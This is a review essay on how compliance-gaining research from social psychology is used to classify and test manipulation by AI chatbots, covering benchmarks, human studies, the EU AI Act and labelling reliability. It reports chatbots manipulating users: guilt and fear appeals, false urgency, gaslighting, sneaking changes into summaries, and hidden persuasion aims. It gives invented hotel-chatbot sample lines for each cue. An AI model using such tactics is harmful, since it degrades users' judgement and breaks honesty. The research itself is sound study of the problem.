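# Using compliance-gaining research from social psychology to classify AI influence tactics

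## What compliance research studies and what AI manipulation tests measure

Compliance-gaining research is the study of how people get others to agree to requests. Social psychologists and communication researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, mostly with small everyday favours like a donation, a signature or a few minutes for a survey. They have named dozens of ways to make a request, such as asking for something small before something large, and run experiments to see which ones raise the share of people who say yes.

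People who build or study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now have a related problem. They want to know whether a model manipulates the people who talk to it, and for that they need a list of things to look for. Some of them have taken the list from the compliance literature. Whether that is a good place to look depends partly on what the two fields measure, which is not the same thing. (People can also use these tactics on AI systems, for instance to get a chatbot to break its rules, but that is a different question.)

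### Compliance, persuasion and manipulation

*Social Influence*, a review of the field by Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), defines compliance as acquiescence to a request. The request may be implicit, as when a political advertisement praises a candidate without asking for a vote, but the person receiving it always recognises that somebody wants a particular response. She can comply without changing her beliefs. For example, a householder who gives a hospice volunteer the ten dollars he asks for has complied, even if she thinks the hospice is badly run and gives only so that she can get back to her dinner. Saying yes to a request, such as by promising to post a cheque, is verbal compliance, and doing what was asked, such as posting the cheque, is behavioural compliance.

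Persuasion is influence aimed at changing what somebody believes or does. For example, the volunteer might explain that the hospice lost its public grant in the spring, and show the accounts. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) note that some scholars count force and threats as persuasion, while others keep the term for appeals to reason. They take a position in between, including both rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They exclude coercion, and also exploitation in the sense of taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances.

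A volunteer who falsely tells a householder that the whole street has already donated is manipulating her. A volunteer who says that only a heartless person would refuse is probably manipulating her too, even if she isn't led to believe anything false. Either attempt can fail, and people often comply with honest requests. So a high compliance rate is no evidence of manipulation, and a tactic isn't manipulative just because it reliably gets more people to say yes.

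Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation to settle the harder cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups: manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. One popular version of the first holds that manipulation is hidden influence. This fits misdirection well but fits guilt trips and nagging badly, because they are hard to miss. The entry opens with ten things Irving might do to change Tonya's mind. In an earlier version, one of them was doing her a small favour beforehand so that she feels obliged, which compliance researchers call the reciprocity tactic. The current version replaces this with nagging. One edit proves little, but it suggests that some standard compliance tactics lie close to the border of manipulation.

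Lay people don't draw a clear line between persuasion and manipulation either. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in the UK about 42 influence techniques. Participants saw persuasive techniques as low in harm and covert, and manipulative or coercive ones as high in harm and overt, which is nearly the reverse of the hidden-influence account. Some techniques fitted both categories, and participants' views varied considerably.

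El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body. A single sentence can also mix the two. When the hospice volunteer adds that even a penny will help, she may well be telling the truth, but she also makes it awkward to reply "I can't afford it".

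### Where the tactics come from

The field has two roots, which produced different kinds of knowledge. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, tested one tactic by experiment, comparing people who had first received a small request with people who had not. Much of the later work follows that pattern. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, explains that researchers usually notice salespeople, waiters and fundraisers using the tactics, rather than inventing them, and then test whether they work. He gives the case of a shoe salesman who claims he can't find the right size and comes back minutes later with the last pair. The wait may sell the shoes, but the customer might have bought them anyway, so researchers need to compare customers who waited with customers who got their shoes at once.

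The other root is a list of 16 compliance-gaining strategies, ranging from promises and threats to moral appeals. Boster (1977), in *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection*, recounts how Marwell and Schmitt drew up the list in 1967 and asked 608 undergraduates which of the strategies they would use. The answers record what people say they would do and don't measure whether any of the messages work, which is easy to forget when a modern labelling scheme uses the list. For example, *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), an analysis of conversations about charitable donations, takes its starting categories from Marwell and Schmitt and from the principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini published in 1984. Dolinski gives Cialdini's six principles as reciprocation, commitment and consistency, social proof, liking, authority and scarcity.

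The table sets out the main tactics from the experimental side, with the hospice volunteer as the requester.

| Tactic | What the requester does | At the householder's door |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | Asks for something small, gets it, then asks for the larger thing wanted | A signature on a petition, then $10 |
| Door-in-the-face | Asks for something large, meets a refusal, then asks for the smaller thing wanted | $200, then $10 |
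| Low-ball | Gets agreement on good terms, then makes the terms worse | $10, which turns out to be $10 a month |
| That's-not-all | Improves the offer before the person has answered | A raffle ticket for $10, and then, at once, a second one free |
| Legitimizing paltry contributions | Adds that even a tiny contribution would help | "Even a penny will help" |
| Reciprocity | Does a favour or makes a concession that the person feels bound to return | A small gift, then the request |
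| "But you are free" | Reminds the person that she may refuse | "Of course, you're free to say no" |
| Disrupt-then-reframe | Says something confusing, then quickly puts the request in a good light | "It's a thousand cents. That's ten dollars. It's a bargain" |

### How to read the effect sizes

Researchers testing a tactic usually compare the percentage of people who agree when the requester uses it with the percentage who agree to a plain request. They combine the two percentages into a single number so they can compare experiments.

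One such number is the odds ratio. The odds of agreement are the number of people who agree divided by the number who refuse. If 30% accept a plain request, the odds are 30/70, or about 0.43. A tactic with an odds ratio of 2.41 raises those odds to about 1.03, which means that 1.03/2.03, or about 51%, agree. The same ratio would raise agreement from 5% to 11%, or from 80% to 91%. The number of people who agree therefore grows by a factor smaller than 2.41, though close to it when agreement is rare. An odds ratio of 1 means the tactic had no effect, and a ratio below 1 means it reduced agreement.

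The other common number is the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no effect. With a yes-or-no outcome and two groups of equal size, it is

r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

where p₁ is the acceptance rate with the tactic, p₂ the rate without it, and p the average of the two. When p is one half, the bottom of the fraction equals 1 and r is simply the gap between the groups. An r of .14 is then a gap of 14 percentage points, say 57% against 43%, which as an odds ratio would be about 1.76. For a request that only 10% of people accept on average, the same r stands for a gap of about 8 points, or 14% against 6%. Some writers square r and conclude that a tactic with an r of .14 "explains" only 2% of the variation in people's answers. That is correct and rather misleading, because a charity that moved from 43 donors per hundred doors to 57 would be delighted.

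A meta-analysis pools many studies of the same question, usually giving more weight to the larger or more precise ones. Suppose a study of 100 people finds a gap of 10 points and a study of 300 finds a gap of 2. The plain average is 6 points, but weighting each study by its size gives 4. Many meta-analyses use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study and estimates the average of those effects. *A meta-analytic review of the legitimization of paltry favors compliance strategy* uses this kind of model and treats the compliance rate, the average gift per donor and the total sum raised as separate outcomes. Separating them makes sense because "even a penny will help" could bring in more donors who each give less. Pooling does not correct flaws in the original studies, and it cannot include experiments that nobody published.

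### Three kinds of AI manipulation test

AI researchers test models for manipulation in three main ways, which differ in who is on the other side of the conversation.

The cheapest tests have no human participants. Researchers write a fixed set of prompts, collect one reply to each and score the replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts meant to draw out six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions. The researchers gave the prompts to 14 models and used three language models to score the replies (known as LLM judges). On average, 48% of replies showed the pattern being tested. The rate was lowest for sycophancy, at 13%, and highest for "sneaking", at 79%, where a model changes the meaning of a text it is supposed to summarise or rephrase. Those models are now old, so the method is of more interest than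 the rates. All three judges were also among the models tested, and the Gemini judge scored brand bias in Gemini's replies more leniently than the other two did. One of the six categories covers compliance with harmful requests, such as writing misinformation, which is a safety problem but hardly a way of influencing the user. Single replies also can't test tactics that need the user to respond partway through, such as foot-in-the-door.

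Simulated users avoid that last difficulty. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a second language model play a user with a personality, some psychological weaknesses and a dilemma. They ran 1,000 scenarios on 13 models, for four turns each, and an LLM judge scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies. Another score measured how far the simulated user kept its independent judgement. Averaged by model and type of scenario, this score correlated at −0.89 with the total manipulation score. However, GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations, so this strong correlation describes how one model reacts, as scored by the same model, and people may give way at quite different points.

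There is some direct evidence that simulated conversations differ from real ones. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 human participants, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) also generated synthetic dialogues for comparison. The model used manipulative cues more often in the synthetic dialogues. The researchers think this is probably because real and simulated participants interact with the model differently.

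In the remaining kind of test, a model talks to people and researchers record what those people believe and do afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues use this kind for their main experiments, arguing that benchmarks cannot replace it because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view. Such studies are slower, and they can cover only what is ethical to test. Researchers may not do participants real harm, so the DeepMind study used fictitious investment funds and food supplements, with only a small bonus payment at stake.

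### Propensity and efficacy

Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative cues, which are features of a message that the evaluation counts as manipulative, such as an appeal to guilt or a false sense of urgency. Akbulut and colleagues calculate it as the share of a model's replies that contain at least one of eight cues. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after they talk to the model. A model that appeals to guilt in 30 out of 100 replies without changing anyone's beliefs or actions has high propensity and no efficacy. Tests with fixed prompts or simulated users can measure only propensity, while studies with human participants can measure both.

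Tests measure both propensity and efficacy because there is disagreement about where the harm lies. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because it tries to bypass the person's reasoning. They use propensity as a proxy for that harm and efficacy as a proxy for harmful results. Google DeepMind's public summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), defines manipulation more narrowly, as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. The European Union's AI Act also focuses on results, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

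Participants may change their minds because the model gave them good reasons, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy.

In these terms, a compliance experiment studies efficacy, while Marwell and Schmitt's questionnaire is closer to a study of propensity, though it relies on self-report. Compliance experiments and the DeepMind study measure different effects, however. In a typical compliance experiment, the control group hears the same request without the tactic, so a difference in compliance can be attributed to the tactic. In the DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues varied the model's instructions, and their control group read a set of cards that already favoured one side. An odds ratio of 2 from a doorstep experiment would therefore be the effect of one added sentence, whereas in the DeepMind study it would be the effect of a whole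 conversation compared with reading the slanted cards.

A model's propensity to manipulate in one setting is also a poor guide to its propensity in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings, from negotiations to tasks in which the model works as an agent. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order in every setting and 0 would mean no relation. Rankings of only six models are noisy, but an average so close to zero gives little reason to expect the model that manipulates most in one task to do so in the next. The main causes of manipulation also differed, with instructions and incentives mattering most where a model had an incentive to misstate its future actions, and task difficulty mattering most where it had an incentive to misstate a fact.

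## Three views on how to classify AI influence tactics

An evaluator who tests a chatbot for manipulation could record which known tactics it uses, whether its messages weaken the judgement of the person it talks to, or how much that person changes. These are the tactics view, the judgement view and the effects view. Most researchers who defend one view also borrow from another.

### The tactics view

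The argument for starting from tactics is that researchers have already done much of the work of defining and measuring them. A well-studied compliance tactic comes with a procedure, a comparison and a measured effect. For foot-in-the-door, for example, an evaluator looks for a small request followed by a larger one, and compares how many people agree to the larger request with how many agree when it is made alone. For a category such as "undermines autonomy", she would have to invent the procedure, comparison and measure herself, and another evaluator would probably invent different ones.

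Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) take this route in *Unraveling SITT*. To detect influence in written conversations, they compiled 58 techniques that they describe as well known and "empirically verified". Most came from a review of experiments by Dolinski and Grzyb, with additions from Cialdini and from Kahneman's work on framing. They included only techniques that make sense in text and that a language model could plausibly detect. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* also takes this route.

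Compliance-gaining labels also have practical advantages. Language models learn from text that people wrote, some of it to sell things or raise money, so it is reasonable to expect them to pick up the familiar tactics. The same labels fit human persuaders, which lets researchers compare a chatbot's guilt appeal with a fundraiser's. Labelling needs only a transcript, so a developer can do it before releasing a model.

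The obvious objection is that a tactic can work without being manipulative. For example, few people would want to train a chatbot not to say "Of course, you're free to say no." Defenders of the tactics view can accept this. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues distinguish social influence in general from manipulation, which they describe as covert or deceptive, and their list covers influence in general. A tactic label then describes what the model did and leaves open whether it should have done it. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that the list identifies manipulation.

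If the tactics view is right, people who use the same definitions should give the same message the same label. A tactic that raises compliance in door-to-door requests should raise it by a roughly similar amount when a chatbot uses it, and most of what chatbots do to influence people should fit an existing label. It would count against the view if labellers kept disagreeing, or if chatbots changed people's minds mainly by means that no catalogue lists. It would be especially damaging if the effects shrank when researchers repeated the experiments or disappeared when a machine made the request, because a catalogue of tactics with weak effects would have little advantage over a list of names that an evaluator makes up herself.

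### The judgement view

Because the same words can inform one person and trick another, El-Sayed and colleagues classify influence by what it does to a person's reasoning. They count it as manipulation when it exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade decision-making.

The definition includes neither intention nor secrecy, although both appear in the philosophical account of manipulation that El-Sayed and colleagues quote just before it. This makes it convenient for testing AI, because an evaluator doesn't have to settle whether a chatbot intends anything, and she can count a guilt trip as manipulation even when the user sees what is going on. El-Sayed and colleagues also borrow a distinction from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby between influence that bypasses reason, by working without the person's awareness, and influence that counters reason, by stirring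 up an emotion or desire that the person is aware of but that conflicts with her considered judgement. Emotion alone does not make a message manipulative, since good reasoning takes account of relevant feelings. For example, a doctor who frightens a smoker with accurate figures may be helping him to think clearly.

To get from the definition to an actual chatbot, El-Sayed and colleagues drew up a map of six mechanisms, which are psychological routes by which an AI system can persuade. They linked each mechanism to features of a model that contribute to it. For example, flattery contributes to trust and rapport, and remembering earlier conversations contributes to personalisation. They then ranked the mechanisms by the risk that using them harms a person's judgement:

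- **Higher risk:** deception, and a group of "manipulative strategies" that includes gaslighting, scapegoating and threats.
- **Intermediate risk:** trust and rapport, human-like traits, and changes to how a choice is laid out, such as defaults and decoys.
- **Lower risk:** personalisation.

Personalisation comes last because tailoring can serve a good argument as well as a bad one. One traveller may care that the train is faster than the car and another that it pollutes less, and telling each the fact that matters to them tricks nobody. But personalisation can make a manipulative message more effective, for example by aiming scare stories at an anxious person. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the ordering "is not an exact science".

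This map draws partly on compliance research. El-Sayed and colleagues chose the mechanisms through a literature review and workshops with academics, and kept only those that existing studies clearly link to persuasion. They cite Cialdini on why people agree more readily with someone they like, and note that most of the evidence on manipulative strategies comes from the psychology of influence. So the judgement view already borrows from the tactics view. The main difference is that a feature ranks high on the map because it endangers judgement, regardless of how many people it gets to say yes.

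### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage that manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy or reasoning. Outcome harm is damage that follows from the changed belief or action. On their account, rational persuasion can cause outcome harm but not process harm. For instance, an AI system could give someone sound reasons to eat better, and that person could then develop an eating disorder.

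They give five reasons for concentrating on process harm:

- A chatbot can adjust to each reply and work over a long period, in steps too small to notice.
- People agree more widely that manipulation is bad than that a particular outcome is. Counting calories may help one user and harm another who is already underweight.
- Outcomes have many causes, which makes them harder to study and to prevent.
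- People choose worse when something has impaired their judgement, so reducing manipulation should also reduce bad outcomes.
- Technology companies had mostly worked on outcomes.

The appeal to agreement is probably the weakest of these, because people can agree that manipulation is wrong and still disagree, as philosophers do, about whether a given message is manipulative.

Following the philosopher Robert Noggle, El-Sayed and colleagues treat manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act, although other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, manipulation counts against an act even when it fails, because treating another person's reasoning as an obstacle to get around is disrespectful. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that she is misremembering what it promised her, so that she will drop a complaint. She scrolls up, sees that she was right, and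 complains anyway. No harm came of the attempt, but most people would still think she had been wronged.

This is a good argument that failed manipulation wrongs people, but a less convincing one that it harms them. The customer who scrolled up kept her autonomy and her reasoning, so it is odd to say that the attempt damaged either. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always creates process harm because it is an attempt to subvert deliberation, but such an attempt can fail without damaging deliberation.

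Akbulut and colleagues' practical argument for counting attempts doesn't depend on this point. They argue that a model's behaviour is what developers can reliably observe before release. They also suggest that if manipulative behaviour turned out to predict changes in people, developers could use it as an early warning, but their own experiments gave little support for such a link.

### The eight cues

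Akbulut and colleagues needed countable cues for those experiments. They consulted university professors in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, partly through workshops, and chose the eight cues they considered most important for tracking threats to people's ability to deliberate. They present the cues as drawn from the 2024 map. The table summarizes their definitions, with invented examples from a hotel-booking chatbot.

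| Cue | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel that they have acted badly, or will do so by not acting | "Your parents have waited years for this trip, and you're worried about €40?" |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones | "People who book late end up sleeping in the station." |
| Othering and maligning | Setting a bad "them" against "us", or blaming someone unfairly | "Guests who complain about our fees are freeloaders." |
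| Doubt in environment | Undermining confidence in information from people or institutions around the user | "You can't trust review sites." |
| Doubt in perception | Making someone question their memory, abilities or point of view | "You told me price didn't matter. You must have forgotten." |
| False promises | Offering a reward that is very unlikely to arrive | "Book now and they'll definitely upgrade you." |
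| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow the norms of a person, a group or society | "Everyone in your office books the flexible rate." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing someone to act by stressing limited time or creating a sense of scarcity | "You need to decide in the next ten minutes." |

Most of these cues clearly correspond to a manipulative strategy on the map. Urgency and scarcity are not on the map, so that cue presumably came from the consultations. Threats and flattery are on the map but did not become cues.

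Some of the definitions require the chatbot to say something false or unfair. A false promise must be unlikely to come true, and an appeal to fear must exaggerate or invent a danger. Other definitions have no such condition. A reply can count as an appeal to guilt even if the user has done something wrong, and as creating doubt in the environment even if the review site is unreliable. Despite its name, the cue for false urgency or scarcity does not require the claim to be false.

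It makes sense to define cues loosely, because someone reading a transcript usually can't check how many rooms a hotel has left or what a user did to her parents. But with loose definitions, a checklist based on the judgement view looks a lot like the tactics view, because each cue is a label for a kind of message, and a judge can apply it without knowing how the message affected anyone's reasoning.

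The DeepMind study's main measures, propensity and efficacy, don't assess reasoning directly. A direct test of the judgement view might compare people who get a recommendation with manipulative cues and people who get the same recommendation without them. If the view is right, the first group should, for example, remember their options less accurately or give less weight to relevant evidence, even when both groups make the same choice. The view would be weakened if both groups reasoned equally well, or if careful raters who had all the facts could not agree on which messages degrade judgement.

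### Significant harm in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including manipulation. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the manipulation ban still stands. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the package added two bans and rolled back nothing already in force.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the current wording. The ban on manipulation applies when all of the following hold:

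- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It does not mention informed decisions, but it also applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

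The manipulation ban therefore requires the evidence that each view collects (a technique, impaired judgement and a changed decision), as well as significant harm. A chatbot might lie to a thousand people about an investment and convince none of them. On El-Sayed and colleagues' account, it has manipulated them or tried to, which is already wrong. On a plain reading of Article 5, it has not broken the ban, because nobody made a different decision. Under the phrase "objective or effect", a manipulative aim is enough to meet one step of the test, but apparently not the whole test.

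A law that bans products may well need a stricter test than an evaluation that helps a developer decide what to investigate next. Akbulut and colleagues count lesser harms partly because of ethical limits on experiments. They also want to detect a wider range of harms than the law covers, and they note that small harms to many individuals may add up to a large one for society.

### The effects view

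According to the effects view, the problem with tactics and cues is that both describe text, while the worry about manipulative AI is about the people who read it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effects on people directly. They asked 1,035 participants in the US and the UK to choose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and to rate their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. The investing statement was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. Participants then talked to a chatbot, which in some conditions had a hidden aim, and rated the statement again.

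Shen and colleagues ran four existing detection methods over the conversations and found that the scores poorly predicted how far people's beliefs had moved. They conclude that such detectors are "linguistic classifiers" and not "behavioral predictors". They grant that finding deceptive or manipulative language is useful in its own right, but argue that safety work should move from detecting tactics to auditing "belief impact", the change in what users believe.

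This kind of audit can detect forms of influence that nobody has named. A chatbot could shift a user's opinion over several weeks by choosing which true facts to mention, without writing any sentence that a labeller would mark. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with only a hidden objective were nearly as effective as chatbots that also had explicit psychological strategies. The audit also avoids the argument about what manipulation is, because two researchers who disagree about whether guilt trips count can still agree that a rating moved from 40 to 65.

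But good arguments change ratings too. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that AI political persuasion depended mainly on how much factual information the replies contained, not on personalisation or model size. In an audit that measured only changes in ratings, the most informative chatbot might get the worst score.

One way to deal with this is to ask whom the change serves. Shen and colleagues gave some of their chatbots hidden aims that would harm the user and others hidden aims that would benefit her. Their taxonomy separates whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong. Whether it is wrong depends partly on how vulnerable the user is, whether she can reverse what she did, and how much power the other side has over her. Another way is to compare the change with what people come to think after informed discussion. Shen and colleagues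 cite a study by Hewitt and colleagues, in which talking to language models moved political opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls, which survey people after they have studied and discussed an issue. Both remedies are reasonable, but they bring back a standard for good and bad influence, which the judgement view was trying to supply.

Google DeepMind combines the judgement and effects views by measuring both propensity and efficacy. Its safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company monitors, now includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. King describes it as a way to track models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The threshold depends on what a model could do to people, regardless of how many cues it uses.

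If the effects view is right, labels should remain a poor guide to how much people's beliefs change, and some conversations without any labelled tactic should change them a great deal. The case for this view would weaken if better labels came to predict change closely, because transcripts cost much less than human participants. It would also weaken if most of the change faded within days. Shen and colleagues collected their final ratings straight after the conversation, so they cannot say how long the shifts lasted. A belief that reverts by the next morning matters less, unless the user has already acted on it, for example by moving her savings.

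### One message under the three views

Suppose a user asks the hotel-booking chatbot about Saturday night. The chatbot checks, finds two rooms, and replies "Only two left."

On the tactics view, this is a scarcity appeal, one of Cialdini's six principles. The evaluator records it and expects it to make a booking more likely. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* can't show whether it will, because appeals to urgency or scarcity, even combined with threats and pressure, made up only 0.2% of the persuaders' turns in its donation conversations.

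Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, the statement is probably not manipulation, because it is true and the user needs it to decide whether she can wait. Even a true statement might exploit a bias, since people tend to want scarce things more than they should. That objection would be stronger if the chatbot repeated the line after every message, or if the hotel released its rooms two at a time to keep the line true. Given once, in answer to a question about availability, the line mostly informs her. A judge who applied the DeepMind definition of false scarcity literally might still mark it.

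A researcher could test whether the line has an effect by showing it to a random half of users and comparing bookings. The two halves might book at the same rate if most users had already made up their minds. The table compares this case with three variations.

| Message and result | Tactics view | Judgement view | Effects view |
|---|---|---|---|
| True "only two left"; bookings stay the same | Scarcity appeal | Probably not manipulation | No effect |
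| False "only two left"; bookings stay the same | Scarcity appeal | Manipulation that failed | No effect |
| False "only two left"; bookings rise | Scarcity appeal | Manipulation | Effect |
| True "that room faces a building site"; bookings fall | No standard tactic | Rational persuasion | Effect |

Tactic labels don't distinguish the true message from the false ones. The failed lie and the harmless truth look the same in the booking figures, which also don't show, on their own, that the successful lie is worse than the warning about the building site. The judgement view gives sensible results in all four cases, but only because the table shows which statements are true. An evaluator with only a transcript would often have to guess which ones are. Article 5 would probably cover none of the four, since an unnecessary hotel booking is rarely a significant harm.

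### Where the views part

Several of the disagreements turn on questions that evidence can answer:

- Do different people, or different language models, give the same message the same label? The tactics view and the judgement view both need them to, at least most of the time. The effects view does not.
- Do the classic tactics work as well as the published experiments suggest, and do they still work when a machine makes the request? The tactics view depends on this more than the others do.
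- Do conversations with more tactics or cues in them change people more? If they do, developers can use labels as a cheap substitute for human studies.
- How much of what chatbots do to people falls outside every list?

No experiment will settle whether failed manipulation matters. Someone who thinks it does has a reason to count cues even if the counts don't predict outcomes, while someone who cares only about outcomes can ignore the counts until they do.

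## Can tactics be sorted and labelled consistently?

Two evaluators using the same list of tactics should give the same message the same label. Otherwise, a count of guilt appeals in a chatbot's replies depends partly on who did the counting. How well evaluators agree depends on the list, and researchers have made many different lists.

### How researchers made the lists

Marwell and Schmitt built their 16 techniques from theory. According to Muir and colleagues, they used French and Raven's 1959 account of social power. In a companion paper, *Compliance-Gaining Behavior* (1967), Marwell and Schmitt called their list of strategies "preliminary".

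Some of Marwell and Schmitt's 16 compliance-gaining strategies are hard to tell apart. In the sample wording in a KFUPM university teaching handout, *Marwell & Schmitt’s 16 Compliance-Gaining Strategies*, a speaker making a promise offers to reward the listener, while a speaker using "positive expertise" tells her that she will have better chances in the future. A manager who says "Take the course and you'll be promoted" could be doing either, depending on whether the manager decides promotions, which is not clear from the sentence alone. "Liking" and "pre-giving" both start with being friendly, but pre-giving adds a gift.

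Other researchers started from what people say when they want something. *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies* (1981) argues that a list made this way is more valid and reliable. *Change My View?* (2026) provides some support for this. It compares two lists of labels for replies in online arguments, one drawn from the literature on social influence and the other proposed by a language model and edited by the researchers. The model's list produced tighter clusters and predicted slightly better.

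Some categories still overlap. Citing evidence belongs to "credibility and authority", while data and statistics belong to "logical reasoning and evidence". Dismissing an argument counts as a challenge, but dismissing a view counts as a diversion.

Unlike lists of tactics, Cialdini's principles describe why people comply rather than what the requester says, so two researchers can agree on what happened in a conversation but disagree on which principle applies. For example, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues put door-in-the-face under reciprocity, presumably because the smaller second request looks like a concession, while *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* puts it under commitment and consistency.

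By the 1990s, the number of strategies had become a problem. According to Changing Minds, a website about persuasion, Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole found more than 820 in the academic literature and reduced them to 64. Their 1994 article was subtitled "Taxonomic disorder and strategic confusion". Newer lists are shorter but still have much of this disorder.

### What the newer lists sort by

The 58 techniques that Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues compiled don't form a tidy list, because they are defined by several different features rather than one. Flattery is defined by what someone says, and foot-in-the-door by the order in which they say it. "Have a face-to-face meeting" is defined by the channel, and "take advantage of a bad mood" by how the other person already feels.

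One message can easily fit two such labels. Their example of "cognitive exhaustion", which they class as an appeal to emotions, is also a foot-in-the-door, because someone agrees to a five-question survey and is then asked to join a list of participants. Their examples for guilt and for "show your disappointment" are nearly interchangeable, since in both the speaker had counted on the other person and now asks for help. Annotators could give a sentence more than one label, which is a sensible way to handle overlap, but a chatbot that makes one guilt-inducing remark may then seem to have used two tactics.

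Muir and colleagues wanted a list that would work in any conversation between two people. They screened 2,129 records, took techniques from 34 articles, and kept those that appeared in more than one kind of setting. This gave 42 techniques, grouped under seven broad strategies. The list omits foot-in-the-door, which their introduction mentions as a commonly known technique. It also includes "make a request" as a negotiating technique, although in compliance research every tactic serves a request.

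The main study left out two techniques that people in a pilot study didn't understand, and its 164 participants rated the remaining 40. The scale ran from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). "Make a request" got an average rating of 3.52 with a standard deviation of 2.23, which is slightly more spread out than if people had picked whole numbers on the scale at random. People who agree that a message is a request may still disagree widely about what sort of influence it is.

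Some lists build that judgement into the labels. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) divides 42 strategies into 31 "aligned" and 11 "misaligned" ones. It counts social proof as aligned, but defines it as pointing to what most people do or believe, "assuming it's accurate and beneficial". To apply this definition strictly, a judge has to know whether the claim about the majority is true and whether following the majority would benefit the user. The list is adapted from one by Zeng and colleagues, which Muir and colleagues note was designed for people trying to persuade language models.

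Tactics can also be sorted by how people process a message. *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasive Strategies in Good-faith Textual Requests* (2021) merges earlier schemes into eight categories. Five of them, such as scarcity and reciprocity, are supposed to let people decide by a simple rule. The other three (credibility, evidence and impact) require people to weigh the information. A true claim that only two items are left could fit both groups, because people could follow a simple rule about scarcity or weigh the claim as information.

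*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* started with 45 strategies and ended with 41, after the researchers tried out the labels, found several hard to distinguish, and merged some. It gives overlapping moral and value-based appeals as an example, yet its final list still separates "moral appeal" from "appeal to values", and "rational appeal" from "logical appeal". It puts guilt under norms and morality, whereas Muir et al. and Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz et al. treat it as an emotional appeal. It also puts "liking", unintuitively, under "call to action".

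The table shows how five lists treat three standard tactics. One list comes from *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019), the source of the donation conversations that *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* later relabelled.

| List | Size | Foot-in-the-door | Door-in-the-face | "Even a penny will help" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marwell and Schmitt's 1967 list | 16 techniques | No label | No label | No label |
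| Wang and colleagues | 10 strategies | Its own label | No label | Similar lines serve as examples of foot-in-the-door |
| Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues | 58 techniques in 9 categories | Consistency | Reciprocity | Consistency |
| Muir and colleagues | 42 techniques in 7 strategies | No label | No label | No label |
| *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* | 41 strategies in 11 categories | Commitment and consistency | Commitment and consistency | No label |

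### How far labellers agree

Lists that differ from each other could still be reliable, if people who use the same list label messages in the same way. The usual measure of this is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of messages on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

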